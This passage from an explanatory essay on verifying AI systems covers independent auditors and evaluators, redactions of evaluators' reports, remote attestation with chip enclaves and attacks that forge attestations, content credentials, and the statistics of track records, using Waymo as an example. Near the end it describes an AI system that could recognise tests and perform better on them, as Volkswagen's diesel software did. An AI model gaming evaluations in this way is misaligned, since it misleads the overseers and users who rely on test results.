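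Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the pay and the repeated measurements. Pollution is also easier to audit than most of what an AI developer does, since a second engineer can measure the same chimney. But the auditors who depended on the plants for work did the same job much worse than those who did not.

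Brundage and colleagues similarly use Enron's collapse to show what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want AI auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving to or from a company they audit, and work on standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

Critics of AI audits fear a system like the old one in Gujarat, in which auditors make companies more credible without scrutinising them. An audit's value, like warranted trust in general, depends on whether the auditors would have reported worse findings about a worse company, and whether the public would have found out.

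### Audits that the law requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU law that makes platforms hear users' complaints, also requires a yearly independent audit of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditors check whether each one has met its duties under the act.

As in Gujarat before the experiment, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. But the act bans fees that depend on the audit's result. It also excludes auditors who have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous year, and auditors who have audited it for ten years running. Platforms must give auditors access to their data and premises and answer their questions. The auditors give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is simply positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will follow the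 auditors' recommendations or why it will not.

A platform must publish the audit within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential passages, but the European Commission gets the full text. The Commission can also investigate for itself and fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

These rules answer much of the objection, because a platform cannot hide a negative opinion and the regulator can see material withheld from the public. But an auditor may still want to be rehired the next year, and unlike the Gujarat experiment, the act does not provide for random assignment of auditors or routine repeat tests. Audits also reveal more about some duties than others. Auditors can count how often a platform gave reasons for removing a post, but whether it did enough to reduce risks to public debate is largely a matter of judgement.

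### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers' arrangements with outside evaluators such as METR are mostly voluntary. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

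Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) gives the terms of publication. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

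Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) described a harder negotiation over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had promised "editorial independence". According to two people familiar with the talks, both companies then sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work.

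The negotiations matter because the facts that would help a rival often also show how risky a model is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made this clear in November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it had announced in October. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its report on four companies earlier in the year, METR had said that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

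METR mainly concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of this acceleration came from using AI in the research. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report, and White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, pointed out that a reason for not publishing something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

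Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The point about authority is hard to dispute. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

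Still, METR (2026) published a review in May saying that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section concerned the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise it. This criticism is better evidence of METR's independence than the November assessment, whose conclusions Anthropic broadly accepts. Amodei had already been warning about the acceleration and calling for the industry to slow down, so the November finding supported his argument.

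METR did scrutinise Anthropic, so in this case the objection is wrong if it means that nobody did. But readers of the November report have to rely on METR's account of most of the evidence, and a client who distrusts METR cannot check it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, wants evaluators to have expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, but the redactions make METR's work almost impossible to repeat.

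### Four assessors and three dismissals

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

With four assessors, OpenAI is less able to rely on one friendly opinion. However, each works within an agreed scope, so they will not necessarily check one another's conclusions. For instance, one might examine a model's behaviour and another its inner workings, and both might be satisfied. If neither looked at what the model could do with the tools OpenAI gives it, there would be an abstraction error even though both assessments were sound.

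Assessors also need employees to speak frankly, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether they can. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

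The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders do not have the evidence to decide between these accounts. A company can have good reasons to control how employees share sensitive information, even with an assessor. But if staff believe that speaking frankly to assessors could get them fired, the assessors will learn less, whichever account is right. Clear written rules about what employees may tell assessors would reduce this danger, as would a way for employees to speak to assessors without a manager's knowledge. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels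 for whistleblowers at the highest levels of assurance, but the dispute suggests that auditors who rely on interviews need them at level 2 as well.

### A deadline for hiring auditors

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. The auditor deadline sets a date for one of the voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September. As Anthropic describes the accord, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

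Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned in September that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science could support it. Cotra argues that companies make few structured safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A good result on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

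This is a serious difficulty for audits of whether a model is safe, but much less so for audits of what a company does. Auditors can already check whether a company followed its release procedure, who has access to its model weights, and whether it reported its test results selectively, provided they do not present their findings as proof that the model is safe.

The objection that audits lend credibility without scrutiny applies most strongly to the new deadline, because a company can meet it just by signing a contract. A lenient auditor with three weeks of outside access would count as much as a strict one with a year inside the company. All six companies have agreed to hire an auditor, so hiring one is almost no evidence that a company is more careful than the others. To learn more, clients would need to know who the auditor is, what it may examine, and what the company can remove from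 the auditor's reports.

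## Attestations: signed evidence of what is running

An audit report describes the system the auditors examined. A lawyer who opens the assistant a month later cannot see whether it still runs the same model with the same instructions and filters. An attestation, a signed statement that something is true, can sometimes settle this. A responsible person or firm may sign it, or a computer chip may produce the signature. Both are called attestations, but they are evidence of very different things.

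### Statements that people sign

A company that wants to show that it manages AI carefully can apply for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. An outside certification body checks that the company has an AI policy, makes someone responsible for it, assesses risks, reviews its own performance and corrects what goes wrong. The certificate covers these processes, not the accuracy of any model. A developer whose assistant gets 30 per cent of citations wrong could hold one if the developer has identified the problem and follows a procedure for dealing with it.

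Accountants can examine whether a company's controls worked over a past period and report what they found. Apple, for example, commissioned such a report on Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The accountants examined whether Apple's controls over the system that sets up the servers worked throughout the period. The law firm could ask its developer for a similar report on who can open clients' papers.

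Readers of such a report depend on the accountants being competent and independent, and the company usually chooses and pays them, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. But people can judge things a chip can't measure, such as whether staff follow a policy when they are busy.

### How a chip vouches for software

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant user what software it is running. It depends on hashes, enclaves and digital signatures.

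A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code whether the file contains one word or an entire model. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so people can treat files with matching hashes as identical. A developer can publish a model's hash without revealing the model.

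An enclave is a protected area inside a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key and a public key. The chip signs messages with the private key, which it never reveals, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each public key, so a valid signature shows that a message came from a genuine chip.

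Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how these parts work together. Suppose the firm wants to check the developer's server before sending it a client's contract:

1. The server starts an enclave and records the hash of each layer of software as it loads. These hashes are called the measurement.
2. The firm's computer sends the enclave a random number that it has never used before.
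3. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a new public key for this enclave. The random number shows that the report is not a copy of an old one.
4. The firm's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the hashes it expects.
5. If everything matches, the firm's computer encrypts the contract so that only this enclave can read it. If any hash differs, it sends nothing.

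The firm can get the expected hashes from a public log. The developer can add entries to this log but cannot remove any without others noticing. The firm also needs to know what the software behind each hash does. If the developer publishes the source code, and building it always produces exactly the same file, experts can read the code and confirm that it produces the hash in the log. The firm does not have to do this itself, since one honest expert who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

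Deployers can use a log in the same way. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a public agency publish the hashes of its model, instructions and scoring rules when it adopts them. An independent verifier would compare the chip's report with this list before the evaluation began. Applicants would have evidence that the agency had not quietly changed the rules after seeing who applied.

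Remote attestation also lets the law firm test the developer's promise to delete clients' papers, which it could not do before. If experts have confirmed that the enclave's software neither stores papers nor sends them elsewhere, the developer could keep a copy only by breaking into the enclave. This works only if experts can inspect the code, because a hash shows whether the software has changed but not what it does with the papers.

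### An audit inside an enclave

A matching hash identifies a model but does not show how good it is. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to attach test results to the hash while keeping the model and the tests secret. Developers do not want to hand over their models, and auditors do not want to reveal their tests, because a developer could train a model on the answers. Instead, the developer would send the model, and the auditor the tests, to an enclave that neither can look into.

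- **Preparing the model.** Enclaves often have too little memory for a full model, so the developer can load the model into one that compresses it. The enclave then publishes a signed statement that the compressed version, identified by its hash, came from the original.
- **Running the audit.** The developer sends the model to a new enclave, and the auditor sends the tests, both encrypted. The enclave runs the tests and releases only the overall result. It also signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model and the tests, and this goes into a public log.
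- **Answering users.** When the developer later loads a model to serve users, the enclave compares its hash with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. With each answer, the user gets a signed statement linking the question, the answer, the model and its audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1, a small open model, on Amazon's cloud. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. They also ran the same tests without an enclave, both on ordinary processors and on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs language models.

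| | Ordinary processors, in an enclave | Ordinary processors, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Multiple-choice questions right | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave. The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. A 500-word answer would take nearly seven minutes in the enclave and less than four seconds on the graphics processor.

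Very little of this comes from the protection itself. The enclave made the model only about 10 per cent slower than it was on the same number of ordinary processor cores. It doubled the cost because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a machine twice as large to get those cores. The rest of the gap comes from running a language model on ordinary processors. The enclave didn't cause the lower accuracy either, since the compressed model did about as badly outside it.

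But compression weakens the preparation step. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could have the compressed model audited and then offer users the full one. The signed statement would prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51 per cent and the full model 59 per cent on the same questions, but a user could not count on the full model doing better on every test. It would be safer to audit the version that people will use.

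### Enclaves on graphics processors

Newer graphics processors can run a model inside an enclave, which removes most of the slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran two models on one such processor with the protection on and off. The protection reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 15 per cent for the smaller model and 17.5 per cent for the larger. (They report drops of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide by the slower speed instead of the normal one.) Answers also took 22 to 28 per cent longer to begin.

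The newest chips may lose even less performance. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. They work for a confidential-computing company, which has an interest in a low figure, but they ran each model on the same machine with and without the protection and changed nothing else.

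Asad and Grunseid found that the extra time goes on encrypted communication with and between the chips, and that the calculations themselves don't slow down. This would explain why *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a loss of speed of up to 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion, which spends more of its time calculating. It may also explain why the larger model lost more speed in the experiment by Wang, Waqas and Smith, since it uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token and so does less calculation than the smaller one.

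In the pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, evaluators used this hardware to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private set. The enclave was meant to keep the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

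Both sides may also need to hide some of their code, which makes it hard to know what the enclave will do with the other side's secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide code if software confirms that it uses only approved operations that cannot send data out, such as adding two lists of numbers. In the pilot, they could not apply this to all of Google's code because replacing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI went ahead knowing this. The evaluators were better protected than if they had typed their prompts into the public product, but they still relied on Google, whose model they were testing, to run the cloud and to sign and verify the attestation.

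### What a firm can buy

Some AI companies already sell or use remote attestation. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer, added it to a service for businesses on 16 September at no extra charge. Cohere says that every answer comes with an attestation report and that it cannot read customers' data. It also plans to publish the software so that auditors can confirm it does not log or leak anything. Kerner could not establish whether verification happens on every request or only when the system starts. A check only at start-up would be weaker evidence about an answer given weeks later.

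Other services differ in how much outsiders can check. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that publishes the hashes of its server software in a log. At launch, outside experts could see which programs Google had approved, but they could not confirm that the servers were running them because they could not yet inspect the attestation evidence. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* sets out a stricter design for running Apple's AI features on Google's machines. Apple promises to publish all the software and keeps a permanent record of every piece of hardware in the system. For parts that could leak users' data, it requires attestations that rest on at least two independent manufacturers.

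A law firm that gets its model through one of the large cloud platforms may not receive attestations. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock gives customers access to enclaves for the models it hosts, although both companies sell enclaves for other purposes. To get attestations, the firm would have to choose a different supplier or run an open model in a rented enclave.

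### Trusting the chipmaker

Remote attestation reduces how much the firm has to trust the developer, but only by requiring it to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer handled its keys carelessly, someone could forge a report that passes verification. Trask and colleagues argue that enclaves make cheating difficult because the manufacturer and the cloud company would have to collude. This is reassuring when they are separate companies with little reason to help each other, but Amazon filled both roles in the prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues. They suggest running an audit on several manufacturers' enclaves so that users can choose which manufacturer to trust, though a flaw in any of the enclaves could then expose the model and the tests.

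Enclaves have also had serious flaws. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail, a cheap attack that defeated the latest protections from all three main chipmakers. The attacker must control the operating system and place a small device between a memory chip and its slot. The researchers who developed the attack built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded by updating its lists of revoked keys, but anyone who checks attestations against an old copy will still accept the fakes.

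Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that it does not design its enclaves to resist physical attacks of this kind. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the trend has been to trade such resistance for speed. That may be sensible against hackers, who rarely get near the machines. But the company that runs the data centre has physical access to the memory, and the enclave is supposed to keep that company out too. The law firm would therefore be safer with a developer that rents its servers than with one that owns them, because a developer that rents would need the owner's help to attach the device.

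Some attacks need no physical access. Researchers claimed that a dishonest cloud company could infer private data by watching how an enclave uses shared parts of the processor. Intel's *TDXRay* (April 2026) responded that programmers can prevent this by following Intel's guidance. The firm cannot easily tell whether the developer's programmers have done so.

### A genuine signature on a bad system

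*AI Identity* (2026) points out that even a perfect enclave runs whatever software someone loads into it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system that attaches a signed proof to an AI agent's response, showing that a particular safety filter processed it. The system detected every change when the researchers altered the filter 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times. But one of the filters caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content in their test, so the rest could have passed through with a valid proof attached.

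The filter's code also has to be public so that users can recognise its hash, but a dishonest developer can then study the code to find ways past the filter. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

An attestation also detects changes only in the parts it measures. Jin and colleagues left the developer's own agent out of the measurement to keep it private, and the underlying model ran on another company's servers. If the law firm's assistant ran in an enclave but searched a database of court decisions hosted elsewhere, its attestation would stay valid even if the developer disconnected the database and the citations got worse. The firm should ask for a list of what the measurement covers and find another way to watch for changes in the rest.

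A signed answer is evidence about only one occasion. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that models often choose their words partly at random, so asking the same system the same question again may produce a different answer. If the assistant invents a case, a signed record can prove which version did it, and a client could take that record to a court or regulator. The record cannot show how often the assistant invents cases.

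### Content credentials

Content credentials apply the same methods to photographs, videos and documents. A camera, editing program or AI image generator attaches a signed record to a file, listing the tool that made the file and any later edits. The record includes a hash of the file, so anyone who checks it can detect unrecorded changes.

Suppose the firm represents a warehouse worker whose employer dismissed her for theft. The employer produces a security camera video of her carrying boxes to her car, and the video has a valid credential from the camera. The credential is useful evidence that nobody generated or edited the video with AI. But it cannot show that the boxes belonged to the employer, or that her manager had not asked her to move them. It also doesn't prove that the camera filmed a real event, because a camera pointed at a screen playing a fake video would sign that recording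 too.

A missing credential also proves little. Most genuine recordings have none, and many websites remove credentials from uploaded files. If the worker has her own video of the manager asking her to move the boxes, the court should not disbelieve it just because her phone did not sign it.

The firm could attach credentials to the assistant's memos too, provided clients did not mistake them for a guarantee of accuracy. A credential could show that the assistant wrote a memo on 3 March and that nobody had changed it since. If the memo cited an invented case, the credential would still be valid, and it would also show that no lawyer had corrected the citation before the firm sent the memo.

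## Track records and what they can show

A signed memo proves what the assistant wrote on one day. To learn how often it is wrong, clients need a track record, meaning a count of the assistant's successes and failures in real use, along with the conditions under which they occurred.

Suppose the firm tells clients that it has used the assistant for two years without a complaint. Complaints undercount failures, since a client may never learn that a citation was wrong. Two years could mean 300 citations or 30,000. The firm also hasn't said which areas of law the citations concerned, or whether the developer replaced the model in that time. A useful record needs the number of failures, the number of uses and the conditions of use, all for a system that has stayed the same.

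### No failures so far

Now suppose the firm draws 300 citations at random from documents its lawyers have checked and filed, looks up each one and finds no mistakes. The error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of drawing 300 good citations in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That is 55 per cent if one citation in 500 is wrong, and just under 5 per cent if one in 100 is. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that would produce such a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

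(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The firm's 300 clean citations therefore support a claim that the failure rate is under 1 per cent. To claim a rate under 1 in 10,000, the firm would need 30,000 clean citations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use the rule when reporting a series of more than 30 patients with no complications.

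One mistake in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so 300 citations with one mistake support only a claim of "under 1.6 per cent". A firm that leaves one mistake out of its count therefore makes its record look much stronger than it is.

The trials must also be independent. If the 300 citations came from ten memos, and the assistant tended to get a whole memo right or wrong, the firm would in effect have only ten trials. Ten trials without an error support a limit of about 26 per cent.

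People can also apply the rule too pessimistically. Suppose a citation can fail because the case doesn't exist, because it doesn't support the argument, or because a higher court has overturned it, and a separate sample of 300 citations checked for each kind of failure finds none. Adding the three 1 per cent limits gives 3 per cent. But if the three rates did add up to 3 per cent, the chance of all three samples being clean would be about 1 in 8,000. The proper limit on the total is still 1 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives this compounding pessimism as a reason for caution when combining such limits.

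The probability that the true rate is below the limit depends on what someone had reason to believe beforehand as well as on the track record, so it is not the same as the 95 per cent. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, recalls 1993 work with Bev Littlewood on claims that an aircraft system will cause no more than one accident in a billion hours. By the rule of three, such a claim needs three billion hours without an accident, or about 340,000 years of flying by one aircraft. Flying before certification added almost nothing to people's existing confidence, which had to come from other evidence, such as how engineers designed the system.

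### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes an unusually detailed track record. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes causing injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 human drivers would have had. By its calculation, they also had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had over the same distance.

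The figure for human drivers was much harder to produce than the one for Waymo's cars. Companies must report crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and Waymo took its own crash data from those reports. For human drivers, it used police records and mileage estimates from the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then raised the count of injury crashes, because drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of them to the police. It also gave more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most.

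These choices are defensible, but they affect the result. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag went off and still found a reduction of 82 per cent, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment.

Waymo has an interest in a good result, but it lets anyone download the data, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has made its own comparison. For *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), researchers read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that 22 per cent met this test, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver. That gave Waymo a crash rate 68 per cent below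 that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks the result down by city.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a human driver | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Crashes counted | Those with a reported injury | Those a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Human drivers compared | Weighted towards districts where Waymo drives | The whole urban area |
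| All cities | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more (small sample) |

In both analyses, Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers overall, but San Francisco is Waymo's best city in one and nearly its worst in the other. This is probably partly because the IIHS figures for human drivers also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's cars do much of their driving in dense districts, where crashes are more common. Most of the apparent difference between cities in Waymo's own analysis comes from the human rate, which varies from 1.95 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the rate for Waymo's cars varies only from 0.52 to 0.86.

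Independent researchers could check the crashes but not the mileage, which no national rule requires companies to report, so Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's figures. They add that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which also meant that fewer people could be injured.

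Neither analysis shows whether the cars cause fewer deaths. The IIHS sample contained no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance. By the rule of three, that result supports an upper limit of 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND Corporation calculation that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo has driven slightly less than that in total and considers the distance too short to judge deaths separately.

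### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing collided. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

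The ban is consistent with the 82 per cent figure. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles to support a statistical one. Even a comparison that covered freeways would have left out these incidents, because it includes only crashes and there were none. The regulator can still reasonably ask what would have happened if a worker had been standing in the closed lane when the car entered it.

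A careful reader of the record could have concluded that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets like those they already use. The record gave no grounds for the same confidence about freeways. Calibrated trust has to be specific in this way, but people can easily remember "82 per cent fewer injury crashes" without the qualifier "on surface streets".

The incidents were better evidence about Waymo's ability to fix a fault. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson says "recurring incursions" into construction zones continued after restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents in May. Waymo had stopped freeway rides then too, and had recalled 3,871 cars for a software update, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. It began restoring the rides in late July. When Waymo next reports that it has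 solved the problem, the regulator will have good reason to ask for more evidence than it needed the first time.

### When the system changes

Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from its past miles. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because a single release might have too few for a useful comparison. It responds that recent driving counts for more because the fleet has grown. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a Waymo total of 170.7 million miles through December 2025, so roughly a third of the record comes from the following six months. Pooling is a fair way to measure what the fleet has done so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the software a car will be running tomorrow.

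Strigini makes a similar point about airliners. Most large types have had low accident rates, but a regulator certifying a new type has to ask whether it is one of the rare ones that will kill many passengers before engineers correct its design.

On the strictest view, every update to the law firm's assistant resets the count to zero. If the old version had a clean record of 3,000 citations and the new one has a clean record of 60, the limit rises from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent. This is too strict if the update changed very little, but the firm needs evidence that the change was small. It could get some from the developer's past updates by treating each one as a trial. If the firm had tested 20 of them and none had made citations worse, there could still be up to a 14 per cent chance that the next update would.

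Retesting is more informative and can be quick. The firm can ask the new version the questions that produced 300 old citations and look up only the answers that differ. If 280 are the same and the law hasn't changed, the lawyers have 20 to check. They should also try some new questions, since an update could have improved the assistant on familiar questions but made it worse on others.

A system can also stay the same while its work changes. A good record in employment law is weak evidence of how well it will handle tax, just as surface streets were a poor guide to freeways. The work may also change gradually, as when lawyers who have come to trust the assistant start bringing it harder questions. The firm should record the type of question along with each result. An overall error rate could rise because the assistant got worse or because its work got harder, and the firm would need to respond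 differently to each.

### Failures that never reach the count

A clean record may only mean that nobody noticed the failures. If people notice a fraction d of failures, n uses with no known failure support an upper limit of 3/(d × n) on the failure rate. Lawyers who rely on summaries without reading the documents might notice one serious omission in five. In that case, 300 summaries with no known omission support a limit of 5 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent they would support if the lawyers noticed every omission. If the lawyers never notice omissions, no number of summaries will support any limit.

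The firm can estimate d from its test with planted errors. If lawyers catch 75 per cent of the planted errors and report 30 real ones in ordinary work, the assistant probably made about 40. This works only if the real errors are about as easy to spot as the planted ones.

People may also notice a failure and not report it. A lawyer who nearly cited an invented case in a filing may correct the error and tell nobody, especially if the firm treats such reports as admissions of carelessness. Underreporting also affects the human crash data in Waymo's comparison. According to IIHS, drivers don't report around half of all crashes, sometimes because they fear higher insurance premiums.

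A clean track record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. If the firm has used the assistant for three years without leaking its clients' papers, and treats each year as one trial, it can claim only that the yearly chance of a leak is under 63 per cent. Its confidence has to come mainly from how it limits access to the papers. A large number of trials is weaker evidence than it seems when many copies of a system can fail together. All of Waymo's cars may handle thousands of ordinary junctions well, but an unfamiliar arrangement of cones could confuse every car that meets it. The failures of the three cars in the Burlingame closure were probably closer to one failure than to three independent ones.

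Finally, a system may behave differently when someone tests it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI system that could distinguish a test from ordinary work might also do better on the test, whether someone designed it to or it learned to in training. In that case, results from ordinary use are better evidence, if the system can't tell which work someone will check.

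### Where to look for failures

Public records of AI failures differ in who writes them and what they leave out. NHTSA legally requires companies to report crashes to its database, but the IIHS researchers still had to do a lot of work to use the data. Companies often filed several reports on one crash, so 1,692 records described 977 incidents. Nearly all the written descriptions had redactions, and companies had blacked out some completely. Because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, nobody outside the other companies can calculate how often their cars crash.

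Researchers can still learn something from a crash database that doesn't record mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that automated and human drivers have, so it can include every company that files reports. But it can't show who crashes more often. If 10 per cent of one company's crashes happen at junctions, compared with 30 per cent of another's, the first could still have more junction crashes per mile.

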